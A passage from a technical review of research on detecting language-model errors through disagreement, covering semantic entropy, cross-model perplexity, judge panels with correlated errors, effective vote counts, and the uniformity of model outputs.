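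Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answers each question three more times, and they compute the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method beat P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people, and P(True) was slightly better once more than 20% of the claims had been rejected.

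A larger comparison found this approach much weaker. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each request, each model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more to compare it with. An automatic judge labeled the claims by checking them against Wikipedia.

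The simplest method they tested for claims is claim-response entailment:

score of a claim = average probability that a sampled answer entails the claim

If nine of ten further biographies clearly imply that someone was born in Leeds, the claim scores about 0.9. A more complex method collects the claims from all the answers, links each claim to the answers that entail it, and scores it by its position in the resulting network. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models for the best version of each method.

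| | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network of claims | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| New questions for each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Small claims are often hard to turn into good questions, which weakens the question method. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model can give different answers that are all true. The claims in the *Nature* study were larger, which may explain some of the difference in results.

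A possible weakness of claim-response entailment is that it lowers the score of a true detail when a sampled biography omits it. A version that penalizes only contradictions avoids this, but it did worse for all five models on both question sets. A claim therefore seems less likely to be true if most samples omit it.

Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the claim scores to rate whole biographies. These averages had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of correct claims. The length-adjusted probability of the answer correlated with that share at 0.47 and 0.56 for the two GPT-4o models, but at only 0.03 for both Gemini models, so its usefulness depended on which company's model was tested.

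Software can use claim scores to edit an answer as well as to rate it. When the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. But of every 100 original claims, 72 were correct, and only about 45 of those were among the 50 kept, so the filter removed about 27 correct claims along with 23 wrong ones. Readers may also trust the edited text too much, since it no longer contains the claims the model was least consistent about. Marking those claims instead of deleting them would still warn readers about them.

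### Letting a second model read the answer

Asking one model again does not expose its confident errors, but a model with different training may not make the same ones. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model process the question and the first model's answer once, without generating any text. They record the probability p₂ that it assigns to each of the answer's T tokens, given the question and the tokens before it:

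cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p₂(token))

The same pass also gives the second model's uncertainty at each position. If H₂ is the entropy of its probabilities for all possible tokens there, then

cross-model entropy = (1/T) × Σ H₂

Suppose the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives the token "1942" a probability of 0.02, "1941" 0.97 and another year 0.01. Cross-model perplexity is 1 / 0.02 = 50, which strongly suggests an error, but cross-model entropy is only 0.15 because the second model puts most of its probability on one answer. If the second model instead spread its probability evenly over 50 years, perplexity would still be 50 but entropy would be 3.91. Perplexity is high in both cases, while entropy is high only when the second model is unsure.

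Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in 14 or 15 pairs per benchmark. They used multiple-choice questions (MMLU), trivia with and without a supporting passage (TriviaQA), and school mathematics (GSM8K). The average AUROCs were:

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's entropy | 0.595 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
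| First model's perplexity | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.533 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

The clear success is on MMLU, but the first model's own signals are a weak baseline there. Four of the 15 pairs use answers from the smallest model, which was right 24% of the time, about the rate for guessing among four options, so its entropy could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the medical exam study by Bentegeac and colleagues, which included much larger models, the probability of the answer letter was a much better guide to correctness than either of the first model's own signals was here.

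On trivia, the first model's own signals often did better. With a passage, its entropy or perplexity was the best of the four signals in six of 14 pairs. When Llama 3 8B answered and Qwen2.5 7B checked, Llama's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for cross-model perplexity. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama as the first model, the AUROCs were 0.810 and 0.688, respectively. Cross-model perplexity can also penalize a correct answer just because the second model would have worded it differently.

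Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU the second model only needs to be different, not more capable. Among pairs at least five points apart in accuracy, a larger gap brought no clear benefit. But in the two MMLU pairs with nearly equal accuracy, cross-model perplexity scored only 0.58, no better than the first model's own signals. In one of them, the first model's own perplexity reached 0.73. No pair had a clearly weaker second model. The evidence therefore supports using a somewhat more accurate model from another family, but not just any different model. Even a stronger second model cannot reveal an error by disagreeing if it makes the same mistake.

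A simpler way to use a second model is to have it answer the same question and check whether the answers match. For pairs more than five points apart, this had an AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU, compared with 0.749 for cross-model perplexity. The gap was much larger on GSM8K, where answer matching had 0.898 and cross-model perplexity had 0.623. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so writing one takes about as much computation as reading one. Cross-model perplexity saves much more computation on long solutions, but it performs much worse than answer matching on them. Asking the second model whether the first answer was correct and recording the probability of "Yes" was close to guessing on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.518.

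### Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model

Companies can save money by letting a cheap model answer most questions and sending only the doubtful ones to an expensive model. Gorbett and Jana measured how much of the accuracy gap this recovers:

recovered share = (accuracy with routing − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% right and the strong one 80%. Sending a random half of the questions to the strong model should give 70%, which recovers half the gap. If sending the half with the highest cross-model perplexity gives 76%, it recovers 80% of the gap. The researchers average this share over all possible fractions of questions sent. Their paper gives zero as the score for random routing, but its formula gives 0.5.

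On MMLU, the first model's entropy averaged 0.546, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, while cross-model perplexity averaged 0.803. Cross-model perplexity had a much smaller advantage on the other tests, averaging 0.628 compared with 0.583 for entropy on GSM8K, 0.681 compared with 0.626 on trivia without a passage, and 0.668 compared with 0.665 on trivia with one. These averages exclude pairs of models whose accuracy was too close for a stable result.

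The stronger model has to read every answer before the software can route the question. Gorbett and Jana argue that this still takes far less computation than having it write every answer. They recommend training a separate router instead if developers have labeled examples.

### Combining both kinds of disagreement

A model can disagree with itself, with other models, or with both. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine the two using only the text of the answers:

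own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

cross-model uncertainty = total uncertainty − own uncertainty

Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Of four other models, one also answers "Sydney" and three answer "Canberra". If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers a similarity of 0, the model's own uncertainty is 0, but its total uncertainty is 0.75. The paper presents the total as a sum, but the term for the model's own uncertainty cancels out, so the method amounts to comparing the model's answers with those of the other models.

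The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. For a fair comparison, both measures used ten answers, with two from each model for total uncertainty and all ten from one model for own uncertainty. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents), 0.14 on questions within a conversation, and 0.13 on translation from German. It was small on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), GSM8K, and questions about scientific papers.

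Hamidieh and colleagues' explanation is that the method works best when models phrase the right answer alike but make different mistakes. It works less well when several answers are acceptable, as with summaries, because disagreement is then a poor measure of quality. Another possible reason for the weaker results on TruthfulQA is that several models have learned the same misconception.

The gains also look smaller in practical terms. When the least certain 20% of answers were discarded, accuracy on HotpotQA was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with own uncertainty. Total uncertainty gave lower accuracy than own uncertainty on TruthfulQA, by two points (at 73.0%), and on GSM8K, by 0.6 points.

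Switching to total uncertainty also raised the AUROC on SimpleQA for two larger commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using only Claude's repeated answers had been barely better than chance at identifying which were right, and adding other models' answers helped only a little.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones best when the first model's answers agreed with each other. Some earlier systems saved money by consulting other models only when the first model's answers varied. This approach would miss the confident errors that cross-model disagreement is best at detecting.

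### Reading the arguments behind the votes

When a vote splits three to two, the minority may have misread the question or noticed a fact that the majority overlooked. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) analyzes the reasons behind the answers to try to tell such cases apart.

DiscoUQ gives the same question to five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions. One copy, for instance, has to look for reasons why the obvious answer might be wrong. If the vote is not unanimous, the model reads all five explanations and rates:

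- how far the two sides rely on the same evidence
- whether the minority adds new information
- how strong the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the explanations diverge early, midway or only at the end

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several numbers into a probability, combines these ratings with the vote share to estimate the chance that the majority is right. Fitting its weights requires questions with known answers. A strong minority argument lowers the estimate, but whether the user should also see that argument is a separate question.

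Jiang tested this on 2,750 questions from four benchmarks and compared it with counting votes and with an aggregator. The aggregator is a single model call that reads the five responses and gives its own answer and confidence.

| AUROC | Vote count | Aggregator | DiscoUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no reasoning) | 0.647 | 0.670 | 0.706 |
| MMLU (three subjects) | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.870 |
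| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.867 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.796 | 0.868 | 0.766 |
| Average | 0.770 | 0.791 | 0.802 |

DiscoUQ's average improvement over the aggregator is small, and it did worse than counting votes on ARC-Challenge. The models got about 96% of those questions right, which left few errors to learn from. According to the paper's abstract, the gains are largest where the vote is closest, but the aggregator did better in those cases, with an average AUROC of 0.736 compared with 0.711 for DiscoUQ.

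DiscoUQ's calibration error was 0.036, much lower than the 0.084 for votes and 0.098 for the aggregator. This comparison favors DiscoUQ because only DiscoUQ learned from labeled answers how to convert its ratings into probabilities. A fairer test would have used the same labels to recalibrate the vote shares. The labels need not come from the same benchmark. When Jiang trained the formula on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was still 0.802.

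Another experiment replaced two of the five copies of Qwen with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, this raised the AUROC of plain vote counting from 0.798 to 0.881, above the 0.867 that DiscoUQ reached with five copies of Qwen. On StrategyQA, vote counting improved only from 0.647 to 0.675, below DiscoUQ's 0.706. Adding a different model can help more than analyzing the arguments, but not on every task.

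### What the signals cost

Every signal based on disagreement needs more computation than token probabilities, which come with the answer. The counts below exclude the answer being scored, except for DiscoUQ, whose five responses produce that answer. The last three rows assume a long answer with 25 claims, ten further samples, and, for the question method, one question per claim and six responses per question.

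| Signal | Calls to a language model | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 10 | 18 to 90 entailment checks |
| Cross-model perplexity or entropy | 1, reading only | None |
| Second model's answer | 1 | 1 |
| Total uncertainty, five models | 10 | Similarity between answers |
| DiscoUQ | 5, plus 0.6 on average for the analysis | None |
| Claim-response entailment | 11 | 250 entailment checks |
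| Network of claims | 31 | About 750 entailment checks |
| New questions for each claim | 176 | 125 |

A small specialized model can run the entailment checks, but Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, so each check required another call. Fewer samples are often enough. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no benefit beyond five, and using five would cut claim-response entailment to six calls and 125 checks. Claim-response entailment was about as accurate as the network of claims, so it is the better default for long answers.

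The number of calls is only a rough guide to how much computation a method uses, because a call can involve anything from reading one letter to writing a page. DiscoUQ analyzes only the 59% of questions without a unanimous vote, so it makes fewer extra calls than the aggregator, which reads the responses to every question. But by Jiang's figures, DiscoUQ's analysis uses 2,799 tokens per question, about twice the aggregator's 1,387.

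## When models agree and are wrong

Disagreement can't expose a mistake that all the answers share, so how far to trust agreement depends on how often errors coincide.

### One model agreeing with itself

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared self-consistency with whether the most common answer was right, using 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers by asking every question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

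The rank correlation was positive in all 12 comparisons but never strong. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The largest model agreed with itself most, but was no more accurate than the middle one:

| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-consistency | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Most common answer is right | 52% | 48% |
| Cases with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
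| Errors among those cases | 36% | 48% |

The published rates imply that GPT-4.1 was wrong about 65% of the time when agreement was below 80%. High agreement made a right answer more likely, but answers with high agreement were still wrong nearly half the time. More sampling would not have helped much, because on 28% of the questions every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer. Asking the mini model to reason step by step lowered its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%.

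Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. In a smaller test with 48 questions, Ding shuffled the options twice. GPT-4.1 chose the same content in all three orders for 56% of the questions, and the mini model for only 35%. Both models also chose "D" about 15% of the time, whatever it stood for, compared with 25% for an even spread.

Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Sampling only until the answers clearly agreed took 60% fewer samples and did not increase errors.

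The audit has several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding repeated the main comparison using known model versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did and was equally accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that its agreement was a worse guide to correctness. A few GPQA questions also seem to have faulty reference answers, and none of the GPT-4.1 models was trained to reason before answering.

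A check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. Overall, Opus got only two or three more questions wrong than Sonnet.

The same check offers some evidence that models from different companies share confident errors. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed. Given how often each model picked each letter, chance would have produced about five matches. GPT-4.1 and Opus chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be luck.

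### Scattered and concentrated errors

Agreement was a better guide on AIME than on GPQA, probably because a wrong answer to an AIME problem can be any of 999 numbers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) turns this idea into a threshold. If the most common wrong answer never accounts for more than 1/L of the total probability of wrong answers, any answer with a probability above 1/L must be right. With two equally likely wrong answers, L is 2 and the threshold is 50%. If all the errors fall on one answer, L is 1 and the threshold is 100%, so no level of agreement can show that an answer is right.

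The experiment measured L on charts, because software can draw the same data in many styles and the right answer to each question is known. Three models read every chart in eight styles. When the most common reading was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, corresponding to thresholds of 67–75%. Half of these errors were more concentrated than the median, so even 75% agreement is not safe. Computing L also requires the right answer, so a user has to estimate L on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over to new ones.

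When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own majority answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs. Their explanation is that rewarding agreement concentrates the errors, and agreement is informative only while errors are scattered.

### Two models accepting the same false claim

When two models judge the same claims, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each accepts as true, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement, FA, as the share of false claims that both accept:

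FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both models accept | Share of the better model's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

Both models are equally accurate in every row, so accuracy scores alone can't show whether one is a useful check on the other.

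Measuring these quantities normally requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each model about both separately. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" has made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens, which the paper calls the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

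Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false one. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a confident right answer when there are no labels.

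The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no output and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. The outputs were strongly biased toward "yes", which inflates both false agreement and the floor. After the researchers corrected for this bias, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, and the floor detected 30% to 78% of these shared errors, depending on the dataset. For the probes, false agreement was 9.1%, and the floor detected 5% to 77% of it.

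The floor is least useful for the best models, because a model that never contradicts itself has a floor of zero, however many false claims it accepts. The method also depends on the two claims in each pair being real opposites. If both are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

### Why a different model family is not enough

A common precaution is to choose the second model from another company or family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with two types of probe. With the first type, choosing a model from another family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

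The formula explains why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, false agreement is 4% plus 16% times the correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. The cross-family pairs also included some less accurate models, which canceled part of the gain. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing who built the models.

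*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. It used the published answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, each with over 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On the first leaderboard, the two models gave the same answer in an average of 42% of these cases, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

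Some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, so models would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. But this less easily explains why some pairs of models share more errors than others. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes become more similar.

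Shared errors also distort automatic judging. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the reference for grading others. A wrong answer then counts as right whenever the judge model makes the same mistake, so the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

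Overlapping training data is an obvious cause, but Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that learning the same false facts can't be the only reason models agree. They showed models a string of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, but some pairs of models agreed more than their general preferences for certain letters would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the highest value was 0.35.

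### What a panel of judges is worth

For larger groups, a formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish. If k votes have an average error correlation of φ, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the k votes. It is k when φ is 0 and 1 when φ is 1.

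Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each item was an entailment test on two sentences, with "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" as the possible answers. A hundred people had labeled every item, and the most common human label counted as right. On 1,000 items the average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

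9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Five such judges would be worth 1.95 independent votes, and a hundred would be worth 2.52. Adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.56.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although finding the best judge requires labels. Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

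Unanimity was still informative, since the nine judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 items they agreed on, compared with 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed. But Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of this quality would be wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items, and these judges were wrong on 9.1%, or 29 items.

Some of these errors may not be real errors. Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labelers. If 45 people choose "neutral" and 40 choose "contradiction", it is hardly a mistake for nine models to all choose "contradiction", even though it isn't the most common human label.

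Kohli answers this with three results. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three datasets. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the labels don't depend on a crowd, the nine models were worth 1.99 votes.

The most useful of these comparisons is with the simulated panels, which draw each person's label independently, so only the mix of clear and ambiguous items can make their errors coincide. On the main dataset, the simulated errors have a correlation of about 0.08, far below the models' 0.391. Ambiguity therefore explains only a small part of the overlap in the models' errors.

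Another part may come from how the models apply the labels. When all nine were wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of items. The models seem to apply that label more broadly than the human labelers did.

Faulty labels could explain more of the overlap, particularly on RewardBench, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time, so a few bad labels would make up a large share of the apparent errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the reference answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Near-unanimous agreement on an answer the key marks wrong is therefore a good reason to check the key first.

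### The ceiling on voting and routing

If every model in a group is wrong, no method that returns one of their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the share of questions that all the models miss. Voting, or routing each question to a single model, can reach an accuracy of at most 1 − β. A system that writes a new answer can exceed this limit.

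The correlation between pairs of models, the figure researchers usually report, is not enough to work out β. Take three models, A, B and C, that answer four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every error correlation is zero. But the ceiling is 75% in group 1 and 100% in group 2. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a good result, since a majority vote gets 75% in group 1 and only 25% in group 2.

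Chen measured β directly:

| | Models | Questions all models missed | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would miss the same 2.1% of MATH-500 problems, but they all missed 5.2%. On GPQA, at least one model answered each question correctly, but this is partly luck, because when 52 models choose among four options, at least one will nearly always pick the right letter. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their answers, they all missed the same ten of 79 questions.

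The MATH-500 figure is probably too high. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a single model, Qwen3-235B, solved 98.6% of the full set of 500 problems at least once in 12 attempts, leaving only seven unsolved. Chen's original pool includes the same model, yet Chen counts 17 problems that no model solved. Chen concedes that the automatic grading can penalize wordy answers, so the software may have failed to recognize correct answers to some of the 17.

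Combining models rarely came close to the ceiling. On a mix of easier benchmarks, a trained router scored 90.6% and the best single model 90.1%. When GPT-5-mini was the router and had a description of each model's strengths, it sent every question to the model that was best overall. Chen also tried majority votes with all 455 possible trios from 15 models. On average, the vote scored 2 points lower than the trio's best member on the easier mix and 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average.

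On a benchmark of Colombian law, a majority vote also missed correct answers that some models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

Liu presents the best case for voting. Liu had four models from different companies answer each problem once, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B. Compared with choosing the most common answer among the 12 solutions, this raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems, and from 11 to 17 correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On GPQA the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

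Liu's explanation is that models are more likely to give the same wrong answer in multiple choice than in mathematics. All four models agreed on the same wrong answer for 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The mathematics results fit the threshold that Khanbayov and Kurban derived, but the MMLU-Pro figure is doubtful. Liu's panel scored only 46% on MMLU-Pro, while Chen measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the panel's four models. Cut-off or misread answers may therefore account for some of the errors.

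### Where independent checks could come from

A check whose errors are independent of a model's can catch more of the model's mistakes than a more accurate check that tends to make the same ones. Suppose a model accepts 5% of false claims. If a second model has the same error rate and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, 2.6% of false claims get past both. If a reviewer instead misses 20% of false claims, independently of the model, only 1% get past both.

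Running a program against tests is the clearest example of an independent check, because the result doesn't depend on whether models agree that the program is correct. On Chen's programming problems, reliable tests could identify a correct program whenever the candidates included one, which would raise accuracy from the best model's 82.5% to the ceiling of 92.1%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that these checks are why generating many answers helps in mathematics and programming. On questions without such a check, they tried five ways of combining up to 125 answers, and none was consistently more accurate than a single answer. Tests can also be wrong, especially if the same model wrote the program and the tests and misunderstood the task the same way both times.

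Factual answers can likewise be checked against a source. A statute or a company's accounts can show that a rule or figure is wrong even when 15 models have all learned it, and the Colombian study recommends such evidence over consensus. But models that search the web will still agree on a wrong answer if they all take it from the same page, so the sources need to be independent of each other as well as of the models.

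Human reviewers are a third option, and the simulated panels in Kohli's study suggest that their errors overlap less than those of models. Having them check every answer would be too expensive, but they can measure the rate of shared error directly by checking a random sample of the answers on which all the models agreed. If they check 100 of these answers and find nine errors, the estimated rate is 9%, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

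Reviewers can find more errors by starting with the claims the models accepted with the least confidence. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting each one. In the most doubtful tenth, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all the claims they ranked.

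## Measuring whether dissent survives in the output

Disagreement between answers can be a sign of error, but people can also disagree without anyone being mistaken, as when they debate whether a city should respond to high rents with rent control, looser zoning or public housing. A confident case for rent control could contain only true statements and still leave out the arguments for the other two policies and the facts and values on which the choice depends, all of which a reader needs in order to decide.

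An output can present one view where people hold several, or agree with a user who is wrong. When several models discuss a question before answering, the output can also omit a minority position. These failures need separate measures because a model can avoid one and still commit the others.

### Comparing a model's answers with people's

The first step is to find questions on which people disagree. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions with two possible answers, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Where they had data on how people answered, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of people chose the same option. The entropy of the human answers is 0.69 nats for an even split and 0.61 for a 70–30 split.

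Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question, and three models each answer it 100 times. Entropy shows how evenly a model's answers are split, but not whether they match people's. A distance does that:

distance = ½ × Σ |share of people giving an answer − share of the model's answers giving it|

| | Yes | No | Entropy | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | – |
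| Model A | 95 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0 |

Model B has the same entropy as the people but reverses the majority. Model C matches their split exactly, yet each of its readers sees only one answer and may never learn there is another side. A reply would be more useful if it explained that opinion is divided about 60 to 40 and gave the reasons on both sides. A good test therefore also measures the spread of views within each reply.

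Radharapu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models often chose "debatable" when the prompt offered it as an option. Without that option, GPT-4o usually picked a side. All five took sides much more often when they judged two opposing answers or took part in a debate. Some of this may reflect the quality of the arguments, since the judging criteria included things like helpfulness and depth. Even so, an automatic judge that grades answers to contested questions may reward one side.

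### How uniform are the outputs?

A request for a metaphor or a motto has no fixed list of answers to count, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the similarity of replies using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers that software can compare. They had 25 models write 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to one request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' replies to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

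That last comparison makes the models look more uniform than they are, because two replies to the same request tend to share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues call it only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the uniformity.

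Counting ideas is easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies. They also computed the effective number of ideas, which is the exponential of the entropy. It equals 2 for two equally common ideas and 1.65 for an 80–20 split. The effective number was 6.2 for all the replies, but only 1.9 after they removed replies that offered several metaphors.

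Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and changing the prompt made replies more varied. Neither study had people write metaphors, so neither shows that models are more uniform than people.

### What gets lost in a discussion

In some systems, several copies of a model, called agents, exchange messages before they settle on an answer. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DelibTrace, a test of what gets lost in these discussions. GPT-5 splits the background to a yes-or-no question into atomic facts and marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the answer. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting position. The agents then discuss the question for three rounds, and an automatic judge lists the facts and the position in every message.

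After each round, the test computes stance entropy, which is the entropy of the agents' positions, and fact survival:

fact survival = facts in both sets / facts in either set

Fact survival compares the facts the agents started with to the facts in their latest messages. If a group starts with ten critical facts and its latest messages contain four of them, fact survival is 0.4. If four agents start out split two to two and end up agreeing, stance entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.

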